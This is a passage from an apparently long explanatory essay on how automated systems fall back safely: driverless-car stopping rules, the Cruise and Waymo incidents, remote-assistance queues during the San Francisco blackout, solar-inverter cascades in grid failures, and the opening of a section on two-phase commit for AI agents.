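The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, objects that J3016's definition of the minimal risk condition makes level 4 circular. If that condition is whatever state the driving system can achieve at the time, the system always achieves it. Any car that reliably stops in its lane when nobody takes over would then be level 4, even though such a car has long been the standard example of level 3.

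Smith proposes replacing the term with two new ones. The attainable condition is the best one the driving system can reach, given its own faults and limits. The expected condition is the one a sound driving system should reach, given the state of the road and the rest of the car.

If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be unable to reach the shoulder, however good its software is. Stopping in the lane is then both the attainable and the expected condition. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, it should still stop in the lane, because that is the best it can do. But the expected condition in this case is a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed.

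With this distinction, regulators could count every stop in a live lane as a failure unless the road or the rest of the car had prevented a better outcome. Smith admits that the weak point is the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the car. A brake actuator could belong to either, so a manufacturer could excuse a bad stop by assigning the faulty part to the rest of the car.

Smith had also proposed a hierarchy of stopping places, running from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, use a similar ranking from BSI, the British standards body. From lowest risk to highest, it runs:

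1. designated parking areas
2. lay-bys
3. hard shoulders
4. soft shoulders
5. side roads
6. bus or cycle lanes
7. stops that completely block a lane.

The car would then adjust the ranking for weather, traffic and the shape of the road. It also has to account for the risk of driving to each stopping place. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives the example of a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), for which the right response might be to halt immediately. Driving on to a lay-by would be unsafe if the shuttle couldn't detect what was ahead.

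### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also hit her. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi stopped, then began to pull over with the woman pinned beneath it, and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). The taxi should have stayed where it was after it stopped. The woman survived with severe injuries.

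Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. The other car was only one car length ahead when it hit the woman, and the taxi had just begun to slow when it reached her.

According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the software had correctly identified and tracked the woman, but it then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business attributes the decision to continue to three mistakes. The taxi did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of its body had hit her, and got its own position wrong.

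The last mistake, CarExpert reports, was a mapping error that kept the taxi from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane. Exponent did not consider this error a leading cause. But because the taxi was already in that lane, pulling over could have achieved very little even if nobody had been under the car.

The taxi detected the pedestrian and stopped, but it misidentified what it had hit and so wrongly treated moving as safe. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Under the threshold rule, the taxi should then stay put whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds about 1 in 1,000. Its software had been tracking a woman directly ahead and lost her at the moment of a collision, which alone should have put the chance far above that threshold.

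An immediate final stop would have needed either a correct classification or a rule that did not depend on one. Such a rule might keep the brakes on after any contact that could have involved a person, until someone has looked under the car. It would leave some cars standing in traffic after harmless bumps. Cars pull over because a stationary car can cause a second crash, but collisions that might involve a pedestrian are rare enough for fleet operators to accept the extra blockages.

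A rule about leaving the minimal risk condition might not have helped. The taxi had stopped, but it had not yet reached the place its software would have treated as the final stop. Even if the first stop had counted as a minimal risk condition, a self-check based on the same mistaken assessment of the collision could have cleared the taxi to move.

The technical evidence comes from Cruise's side. Koopman (2024), who researches automated vehicle safety, relies on an 86-page analysis that Cruise commissioned from Exponent and published with redactions. Cruise had also been slow to disclose the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise acknowledges that this was partly because it had not mentioned the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

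### Blocked roads and emergency crews

A stopped car can also do harm by blocking someone's way. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that emergency services in San Francisco recorded at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work, a figure that later rose to 74. None definitively led to anyone being harmed, but such harm would be hard to establish, because a patient who dies after an ambulance arrives two minutes late might have died anyway.

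*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 entries from news reports, a legislative hearing, city records and a court case, and sorts them by the part of the system that failed. Perception detects and recognises what is around the vehicle, planning chooses its path, and control carries out the plan by steering, braking and accelerating.

| Failure | Entries | Example |
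|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires |
| Planning | 1 | Cars pulled over in bad weather but partly blocked traffic |
| Control | 2 | About ten taxis stopped together in narrow streets |
| Perception and planning | 2 | A taxi blocked an ambulance near a shooting |
| Perception and control | 2 | A taxi drove away from police officers |
| Planning and control | 3 | Taxis repeatedly stopped in front of buses and trams |

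The ambulance in the table was going to a 2026 shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The taxi had not hit anything, but it stood in the road until emergency workers steered it out of the way.

The list shows the range of problems but not how often each occurs, and some of the labels are doubtful. If a taxi's software plans a stop in a bus lane and the taxi stops there, the fault lies in perception or planning, not control. Tandon and colleagues also describe a case, apparently the Cruise crash, in which a car pinned a pedestrian and caused further harm by stopping suddenly. Exponent found, however, that the further harm came from the taxi moving again.

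Tandon and colleagues' main argument holds despite these objections. A car that stops when it is uncertain relies on everyone else to get around it. Other drivers usually can, but a fire engine in a narrow street may not be able to. Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognise emergency workers and follow their gestures and spoken instructions, so that a firefighter could wave one out of the way.

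The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) told developers in a letter on 8 July that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

NHTSA called this a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A car can be functionally insufficient even when every part works as designed, so a developer can't answer the complaint by showing that nothing broke. The letter set no technical standard, but NHTSA called developers to meetings by the end of the month and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns.

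It is unclear whether the problem was getting worse. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency service leaders in San Francisco and Austin told regulators that performance was "backsliding", particularly at Waymo, the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. But Waymo's fleet was also growing, so emergency crews would have met more stranded taxis even if each taxi had behaved as well as before.

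A few days before the letter, crowds leaving San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks had brought traffic to a standstill. According to Silicon Canals, several Waymo taxis ran out of battery while idling in the jam and had to be towed. A car that is waiting safely can therefore become an obstacle that can't be moved remotely.

Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that California adopted rules on 28 April that let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. The rules also let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operations without suspending the company's whole permit, and the DMV used that power in November.

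### Cars that kept going

The November restriction concerned cars that kept driving when they should have stopped or slowed down. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* traces the history of Waymo's freeway (motorway) service, and Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) gives the dates of the latest incidents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
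| November 2025 | Waymo starts driverless rides on California freeways |
| May 2026 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes, and Waymo pauses freeway rides |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalls about 3,900 cars |
| July 2026 | Freeway rides resume after a software update |
| 5 November 2026 | Three cars enter a construction closure near Burlingame |
| 6 November 2026 | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
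| 11 November 2026 | California bars Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 20 November 2026 | Waymo issues another recall |

In the worst of the May incidents, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes on one day. Freedom Bunker quotes two explanations from the June recall filing. The cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might enter one by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second explanation suggests that software meant to keep a car away from one danger, such as fast traffic in the next lane, sometimes sent it towards another.

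Speed makes such choices harder. At 65 miles (105 kilometres) per hour, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 140 metres to stop. If it recognises the cones only 100 metres ahead, it has already passed the commitment point for gentle braking. It has to brake at more than 4 m/s² with traffic behind it, find a gap in the next lane, or drive into the closure. A remedy therefore has to make the car recognise closures earlier as well as give them more weight in its decisions.

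The police incident was different because stopping would also have been wrong. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a "traffic break", patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. Drivers should slow down and stay behind the patrol cars. The Waymo tried to get past, and several officers had to block it with their cars. An emergency stop in its lane would have made it a new obstacle for the drivers behind.

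The DMV concluded that Waymo's freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, including for construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV also pointed out that the November incidents followed corrective measures for similar ones in May. Any tests the update passed in between therefore did not show that Waymo had solved the problem.

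The recall of 20 November covers closed freeway lanes and intersections where a police officer or city worker directs traffic by hand. Waymo is making the changes through a software update. Hogan notes that the car may lose sight of the person directing it, or that somebody who is not a police officer may wave it through a red light. The car has to obey some hand signals, or it will block roads or ignore the police, but it is easy to misdirect if it obeys everybody.

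### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the same percentage and a claimed 95 percent reduction in serious crashes. Both figures can be right and the complaints from fire crews and the DMV can still be justified.

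A crash rate is the number of collisions per mile driven, so it leaves out any harm to a patient whose ambulance is blocked by a stopped taxi. Suppose a fleet makes 100 unplanned stops in a million miles, and each blocks a lane for ten minutes. If an update doubles the number of stops, the total blockage rises from 1,000 to 2,000 minutes, but the crash rate may stay the same or even fall, because a car that stops more often has fewer chances to hit something.

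Errors per mile is also a poor measure of how safely driverless cars handle lane closures, because cars rarely meet them. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway lane once every 5,000 miles and wrongly enters one in every 100. It would make one such mistake every 500,000 miles, but one in every 100 driverless cars that reach a closure would still drive into the lane where people may be working.

Waymo had also offered freeway rides for only about half a year when it paused them in May, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. Waymo stresses that the November construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions, which is reassuring but weak evidence. If 16 cars had entered closures without hurting anyone, the chance of an injury each time could still be as high as 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

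A city has to cope with the total number of problems, which can rise even when the rate per mile falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although the newspaper's analysis of federal data showed the crash rate per million miles falling. The number of blocked roads can increase in the same way.

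More useful measures would be the minutes of blocked lane per 1,000 trips, how many emergency crews are delayed and for how long, and the share of closures that cars enter. San Francisco's 74 reports are a start, but without the number of trips or emergency calls involved, they can't be used to compare companies or software versions.

### Leaving the stopped state

A stopped car blocks its lane until it drives on or somebody moves it, and rules differ on who can make that decision. Kröger and Brettin compare several of these rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds a rule for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour.

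| Rule | What it takes to leave the minimal risk condition |
|---|---|
| EU, fully automated vehicles | The car's self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause has gone |
| EU, automated valet parking | A driver may switch the car to manual and drive it away |
| ISO 23793-1 | A person must always take part |
| Germany | An operator accepts a manoeuvre the car proposes, or suggests another |
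| Switzerland | If the car cannot move off by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it |

Under the general EU rule, a car that stopped for heavy rain could drive on once its own checks showed that the rain had eased. Under the ISO standard, it would have to wait for a person. The EU approach clears the road sooner but offers less protection when the car has misidentified why it stopped. A manufacturer could allow self-checks for simple causes such as rain and require a person after a collision, but this would not satisfy the ISO standard.

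The valet parking rules also try to prevent needless stops. If a brief positioning error makes the car seem to have left its operating area, it does not have to enter a minimal risk condition and can continue as soon as it has confirmed where it is. Damage or misuse, however, must lead directly to a stop.

Kröger and Brettin find a larger gap in the rules for cases where the cause of the stop persists. They list nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned automated car might have to stop, such as a power failure, flash ice, a lost radio link or interference by a passenger. The rules they reviewed do not specify how to remove a car that is still defective, or whether a car may continue after a partial failure such as the loss of its backup power supply. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual.

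After a driverless car stops, somebody has to decide whether to move it, which can also be dangerous. The radio link may fail during the move, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers who have got used to the car being stationary may not expect it to start moving.

Rejoining traffic from a motorway shoulder can be difficult even for a car with no faults. Suppose the shoulder ahead is blocked, so a driverless car must accelerate in the traffic lane, at 2 m/s², to a traffic speed of 30 m/s. It takes 15 seconds and travels 225 metres, while a car behind at traffic speed travels 450 metres. To finish with a two-second gap between them, the driverless car needs the next vehicle to be at least 285 metres, or 9.5 seconds, behind when it sets off. If 1,200 vehicles an hour pass at random in that lane, about one gap in 24 is long enough. The car may therefore have to stay on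 the shoulder after the reason for stopping has gone.

Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the causes with up to eight experts, asking yes-or-no questions about what might happen next. In most cases the car could begin its manoeuvre and stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in conditions that broke traffic rules or went beyond its design. A brainstorming exercise can't show how common such cases are, but it does show that problems can also arise outside the stop itself.

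### Places to stop

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if roads had better places to stop. García and colleagues propose two kinds of stopping place for motorways. An emergency refuge lane runs beside the hard shoulder and has room for several vehicles, so the shoulder stays free. A safe harbour is a parking area away from the main carriageway, for example in the unused land between the ramps of a junction.

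A safe harbour has more space than a refuge lane, is better protected and is farther from fast traffic, but a damaged car may have to travel farther to reach one. If safe harbours were 5 kilometres apart, a car driving on the shoulder at 30 kilometres per hour could need ten minutes to reach the next one. With refuge lanes every kilometre, it would need at most two. The extra eight minutes are worthwhile only if the car will be waiting long enough for the safer position to make up for them.

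To help set the dimensions of a refuge lane, García and colleagues had drivers pull in behind a parked car at 10, 20 and 30 kilometres per hour. They used three ordinary cars of different lengths, repeated the manoeuvre ten times at each speed, and measured the gap to the parked car, the position within the lane and the time taken. Because people drove undamaged cars, the results are more useful for estimating how much space a normal car needs than for predicting how accurately a faulty automated car would park.

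A roadside refuge such as a shoulder may also lack room if several vehicles from one fleet need it, as Kröger and Brettin note in a study confined to private cars. Neither kind of refuge helps a car that has lost its steering or power and must stop where it is.

García and colleagues designed their refuges for motorways, but most of the reported conflicts with emergency crews happened in cities. On a city street, the nearest equivalent is an empty space at the kerb. A taxi can use one only if it can still detect its surroundings and steer, and emergency vehicles may need that space if there is a fire or a shooting nearby.

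## Fallbacks that need a person or that many systems take at once

Some fallbacks depend on a limited resource, such as kerb space, a person's attention or a power grid's spare capacity. An empty space at the kerb has room for one driverless taxi, but not for the twenty behind it. Tests of a single machine seldom reveal such a limit, because one machine rarely uses up the resource.

### Handing control to a driver

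A level 3 car relies on its driver as the fallback, and the driver may be reading or eating when asked to take over. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins to stop the car, unless there is a severe fault. At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in that time.

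Most drivers respond well within ten seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road, which level 3 allows.

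In the simulator experiment reported in *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. A car at 130 kilometres per hour travels more than 1.2 kilometres in that time. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the controls, but probably not enough for them to drive as well as usual.

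A driver can also disturb a fallback that is working. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, ran four studies of what happens when a car starts to stop itself with a driver on board. Drivers often intervened, mainly because they would have chosen a different manoeuvre. Karakaya found that certain measures, such as helping the driver decide based on traffic in the neighbouring lanes, could reduce the risk of a collision in some circumstances. A designer could also block the driver's controls during the stop, but the driver then couldn't respond to a hazard that the car had missed.

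### Confirmation from a distance

Each level 3 car has its own driver, but driverless taxis share a much smaller number of remote agents. When a Waymo car needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends a request to an agent, who gives advice that the car can accept or reject but does not steer or brake. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which works well as long as few cars request help at once.

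Outsiders can't check how close the system normally runs to its limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that the senator asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later. Many traffic lights went dark. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars.

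Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, Waymo (2026) says the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm.

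The fullest figures come from that filing and from the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the affected area, noon to 11 pm | 829 |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 |
| Stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | Over 96% |
| Separate incidents reported to the city, 2 pm to midnight | 42 (6 on the previous Saturday) |
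| Dispatchers' calls to Waymo's emergency hotline | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in all |
| Longest time one member of staff spent on the hotline | 53 minutes |
| Delay to one ambulance | 40 minutes |
| Delay to one public transport vehicle | 41 minutes |

The 829 cars in the area made the 1,593 stops, an average of nearly two each. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, mistook the stops for more than 1,500 separate cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. People had to retrieve about 60 cars by hand, though a few of these had parked out of the way of traffic.

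Waymo treats the durations of the stops as confidential, so only the company and the state regulator know how long the cars stood. By definition, each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours. The true total must be higher, since some cars stood long enough to delay an ambulance and a public transport vehicle by about 40 minutes.

SFMTA accepts that it cannot use its records to separate the effect of the stopped cars from that of the blackout. Calls to 911 rose by about 40 percent that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars. The effect of the cars is clearer in individual cases, such as when firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car so that more crews could get through.

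Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its waiting cars had also slowed its hotline's answers to emergency crews. Crews who needed a car moved therefore had to wait longer for the company's help.

The city received most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company let trips in progress continue so riders could reach their destinations. The remaining cars still had to cross dark intersections to park or return to a depot, and power had failed at some of Waymo's facilities.

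In its filing, Waymo attributed the problem to the number of requests. Experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile phone connection. An earthquake that also cut the connection could be worse, because a car would get no reply even if agents were free.

### A queue for attention

A simple queue shows how this can happen. The inputs are illustrative, although the staffing and fleet size resemble Waymo's. Suppose 70 operators each handle two requests a minute, for a total of 140. If 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, 200 arrive each minute, and the backlog at first grows by about 60 a minute.

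It does not grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If W cars are standing still, the others send

(1,000 − W)/5

requests a minute. This falls to 140 when W is 300. The queue therefore settles with 300 cars standing in the road, each for about 2.1 minutes at a time. It gets there quickly, with about 200 cars standing after five minutes and nearly 290 after fifteen.

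The number of standing cars depends heavily on how often each car asks:

| Each moving car asks every | Requests a minute at first | Cars standing once the queue settles | Time each one stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 17 | About 8 | Half a minute |
| 8 minutes | 125 | About 60 | Just over half a minute |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 333 | 580 | 4.1 minutes |

On a normal day, each car requests help once an hour, and the operators are busy about 12 percent of the time. They can still keep up if a blackout causes each car to request help every eight minutes, but a slightly worse blackout increases the number of stopped cars fivefold. In a test with one car, or with fifty, operators would answer every request after half a minute.

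The jam can also slow the operators who are clearing it. If stopped cars make the streets harder to interpret and each request takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the operators clear only 93 requests a minute. About 530 cars then stand for nearly six minutes each. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, warns that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral in a similar way. Smith also noticed that some stopped taxis were blocking others, so the order in which operators answer requests matters. Helping the third car in a line achieves nothing until the first two have moved.

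The example does not reconstruct the events of 20 December. Even if Waymo's cars had crossed all 7,000 dark signals in a single hour and requested confirmation once at each, they would have made only 117 requests a minute, which the operators in the example could handle. Waymo's agents must have been slower or fewer than those operators, or busy with other cities, or the cars must have sent several requests at the same intersection. Without Waymo's request rate and handling times, it is impossible to tell which.

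### Power equipment that disconnects

Power equipment can cause a similar problem without any people in the queue. A generator disconnects from the grid when the voltage or frequency strays too far from normal, because staying connected might damage it. So does a solar inverter, which turns a panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. This is a sensible fallback for one house, but if 200,000 inverters of 5 kilowatts each have the same setting, they all disconnect together and remove 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The grid is already in difficulty when this happens, and every other machine depends on the same reserve of spare power.

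On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines. After one of them, nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power stopped flowing. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, published its investigation in *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

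NERC found that about 700 megawatts was lost because inverters had calculated a frequency below 57 hertz from a briefly distorted signal. The grid's actual frequency never fell below 59.8 hertz, against a normal 60. Most of the other inverters paused because the voltage had dipped. The inverters that miscalculated the frequency had made a false abort, and they did so together because they all measured it the same way. One remedy was to have inverters wait before acting on an abnormal frequency, so that a brief distortion could pass.

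The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was far larger. The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation reports that restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

A European expert panel concluded that a combination of causes was responsible, including oscillations, weak voltage control and the disconnection of generators in Spain (final report, summarised by the association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, 2026). Voltage rose quickly, and more and more generators disconnected. Each disconnection could push the voltage higher, because the grid lost any help the generator had been giving to hold it down, and because power lines tend to raise voltage when they carry less power. The next generator then reached its limit sooner.

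PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that operators' measures against oscillations in the half-hour before the collapse inadvertently raised the voltage. During the collapse, automatic systems cut off customers, the standard fallback when a grid has too little power. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains that this could not stop a blackout caused by excess voltage. Cutting off customers may even have raised the voltage further, because it lightens the load on the lines.

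### Rules that keep equipment connected

Ride-through rules limit this kind of cascade by specifying how far, and for how long, the voltage or frequency can stray before a machine may disconnect. In continental Europe, for example, generators covered by the EU's grid code must keep running indefinitely between 49 and 51 hertz, and for at least 30 minutes between 51 and 51.5 hertz. The rules generally require a machine to stay connected through a deep voltage dip for a fraction of a second and through a shallow one for longer.

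The threshold rule for aborting shows why a regulator has to set these limits. The owner of one inverter loses almost nothing by disconnecting needlessly, so the owner's best threshold is low. But if thousands of owners choose that threshold, their false aborts harm the whole grid.

Staying connected also puts more stress on equipment, and owners of older machines may have to change settings or replace parts. If machines had to stay connected through too wide a range of conditions, a disturbance could wreck generators that would otherwise have been ready to restart within minutes. Rules therefore let a machine disconnect once conditions pass set limits.

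So ride-through alone cannot stop a voltage that keeps rising, because every machine eventually reaches its limit. Something also has to bring the voltage down, which is why the Iberian panel made recommendations on voltage control. The rules work only if machines follow them, and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel wants stricter adherence to disconnection settings.

Small solar systems are harder to manage because an operator who watches only the main transmission grid may not foresee when they will disconnect. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that many inverters disconnected because of high voltage on the day of the blackout, and that small systems can be sensitive to high voltage even when the main grid is within its limits.

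### Comparing the remedies

A taxi company can shorten its queue by having fewer requests, more people to answer them or fewer cars on the road at once. The table applies each remedy to the example of 1,000 cars that each send a request every five minutes.

| Remedy | What would stop the queue growing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | 30 more operators | Pay and training for people who are rarely needed |
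| More authority for the car | Each car asks every ten minutes | Some wrong decisions that a person would have caught |
| Smaller fleet | 700 cars | Fewer rides every day of the year |
| Staggered withdrawal | Park 300 cars early and recall them in groups | Parking space, battery charge and cancelled rides |

Reserve staff are useful only if they can start within minutes, since the queue in the example reaches two-thirds of its full size after five minutes. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

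California considered a fixed staffing ratio for driverless vehicles. The California Legislature's *SB 1246*, a bill analysis, records a change from one remote worker per three passenger cars to one per five. At the second ratio, 1,000 cars would require 200 remote workers, twice as many as the example needs. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that a ratio ignores how often cars request help. The objection is fair, but a rule based on requests would need the figures that the companies refuse to disclose.

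Waymo has mostly chosen to give its cars more authority. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they request confirmation less often. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It told the city hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and begun to sort problems by priority, but did not say how many staff it had added.

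The value of asking a person depends on how many errors the person catches. Suppose a car that decides alone makes a dangerous crossing in one of every 100,000 crossings, and asking a person prevents nine-tenths of those. If the fleet makes 200 crossings a minute at dark signals for six hours, deciding alone leads to about 0.7 dangerous crossings instead of 0.07. The company has to weigh that difference against hundreds of cars stopped in the road for the same six hours. In an ordinary hour, with few dark signals and plenty of free operators, asking causes very little delay, and the car should keep asking.

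Remote agents also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, argues that less human involvement would make the cars safer. The 7,000 crossings give his argument some support for dark signals, but Waymo has not said how many involved a remote agent.

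A permanent limit on fleet size is the simplest remedy to enforce, and it also works in unforeseen emergencies. But it keeps cars off the road every day to prevent a rare jam. If Waymo's cars have as few injury crashes as its own figures suggest, and people would otherwise drive themselves, the limit could cause more injuries than it prevents. SFMTA makes the milder request that a company's emergency planning grow with its fleet.

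Regulators have let the fleet grow. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stopped cars might block its trams, citing the December blackout. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled that safe operation on public roads was the DMV's responsibility. They approved the expansion on 14 August, after asking Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions.

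Withdrawing cars early, for only a few hours, gives much of the benefit of a smaller fleet. The company must do this before the fleet reaches its own commitment point, when most cars need an answer before they can move. After that, the company can't clear the streets without the operators, who are already overloaded. On 20 December, Waymo suspended rides almost an hour after requests surged. It then told its cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

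Sending cars back in waves prevents the return from causing another jam. If a depot can admit ten cars a minute, 1,000 cars need 100 minutes however they arrive. Sending ten a minute keeps the rest parked instead of filling the surrounding streets. The last cars need enough battery to reach the depot and somewhere legal to wait, which a crowded city may not have.

Preparing for one kind of emergency may not help in another. Stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock in San Francisco on the Fourth of July, just over six months after the blackout. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

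California's SB 1246 is now law. From July 2028, robotaxi companies must have local technicians and report system-wide failures, and they face fines if a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The 40-minute ambulance delay would probably have exceeded that limit, but a 20-minute delay can also be fatal.

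The duty to report failures could create another queue. An earlier version of the bill counted any event that might affect several cars as a fleetwide emergency. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) warned that notices about minor incidents might overload the emergency officials who receive them.

Companies can look for such limits before an emergency exposes them. SFMTA wants them to rehearse their plans with city agencies, on paper and on the road. A company could also send its control room simulated requests from 1,000 cars at once, during an ordinary shift and without warning, and measure how long the last car waits.

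## Software agents and actions that cannot be undone

A database that waits for an answer can block everyone who needs the same records, just as a waiting driverless taxi can block a street. Database engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and their methods now matter for AI agents, which use a large language model to carry out tasks by calling tools such as a booking service or a mail server. An agent can send an email or delete a file in a fraction of a second and may be unable to undo it.

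### Two-phase commit

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect entirely or not at all. If a bank moves £100 between two accounts, its database must record both the withdrawal and the deposit, or neither. Until the database commits the transaction, it can still abort and keep the old balances.

This is harder when the accounts are at two banks with separate databases, because either one may fail partway through. The classic solution is two-phase commit, which a program called the coordinator runs in two steps:

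1. The coordinator asks each database whether it can make its change. A database that can do so saves the change in a form that will survive a crash, locks the affected records and votes yes.
2. If every vote is yes, the coordinator tells the databases to make their changes permanent. Otherwise, it tells them all to abort.

A database can abort on its own until it votes yes, after which it has to wait for the outcome. Suppose the paying and receiving banks' databases both vote yes to a £100 transfer, and the coordinator fails after telling only the paying bank to commit. If the receiving bank then aborts, the £100 disappears. But the receiving bank cannot distinguish this from a case in which the paying bank voted no, where committing would create £100 from nothing. Voting yes is an unusual commitment point because the database gives up its right to abort before it knows whether the transaction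 will go ahead.

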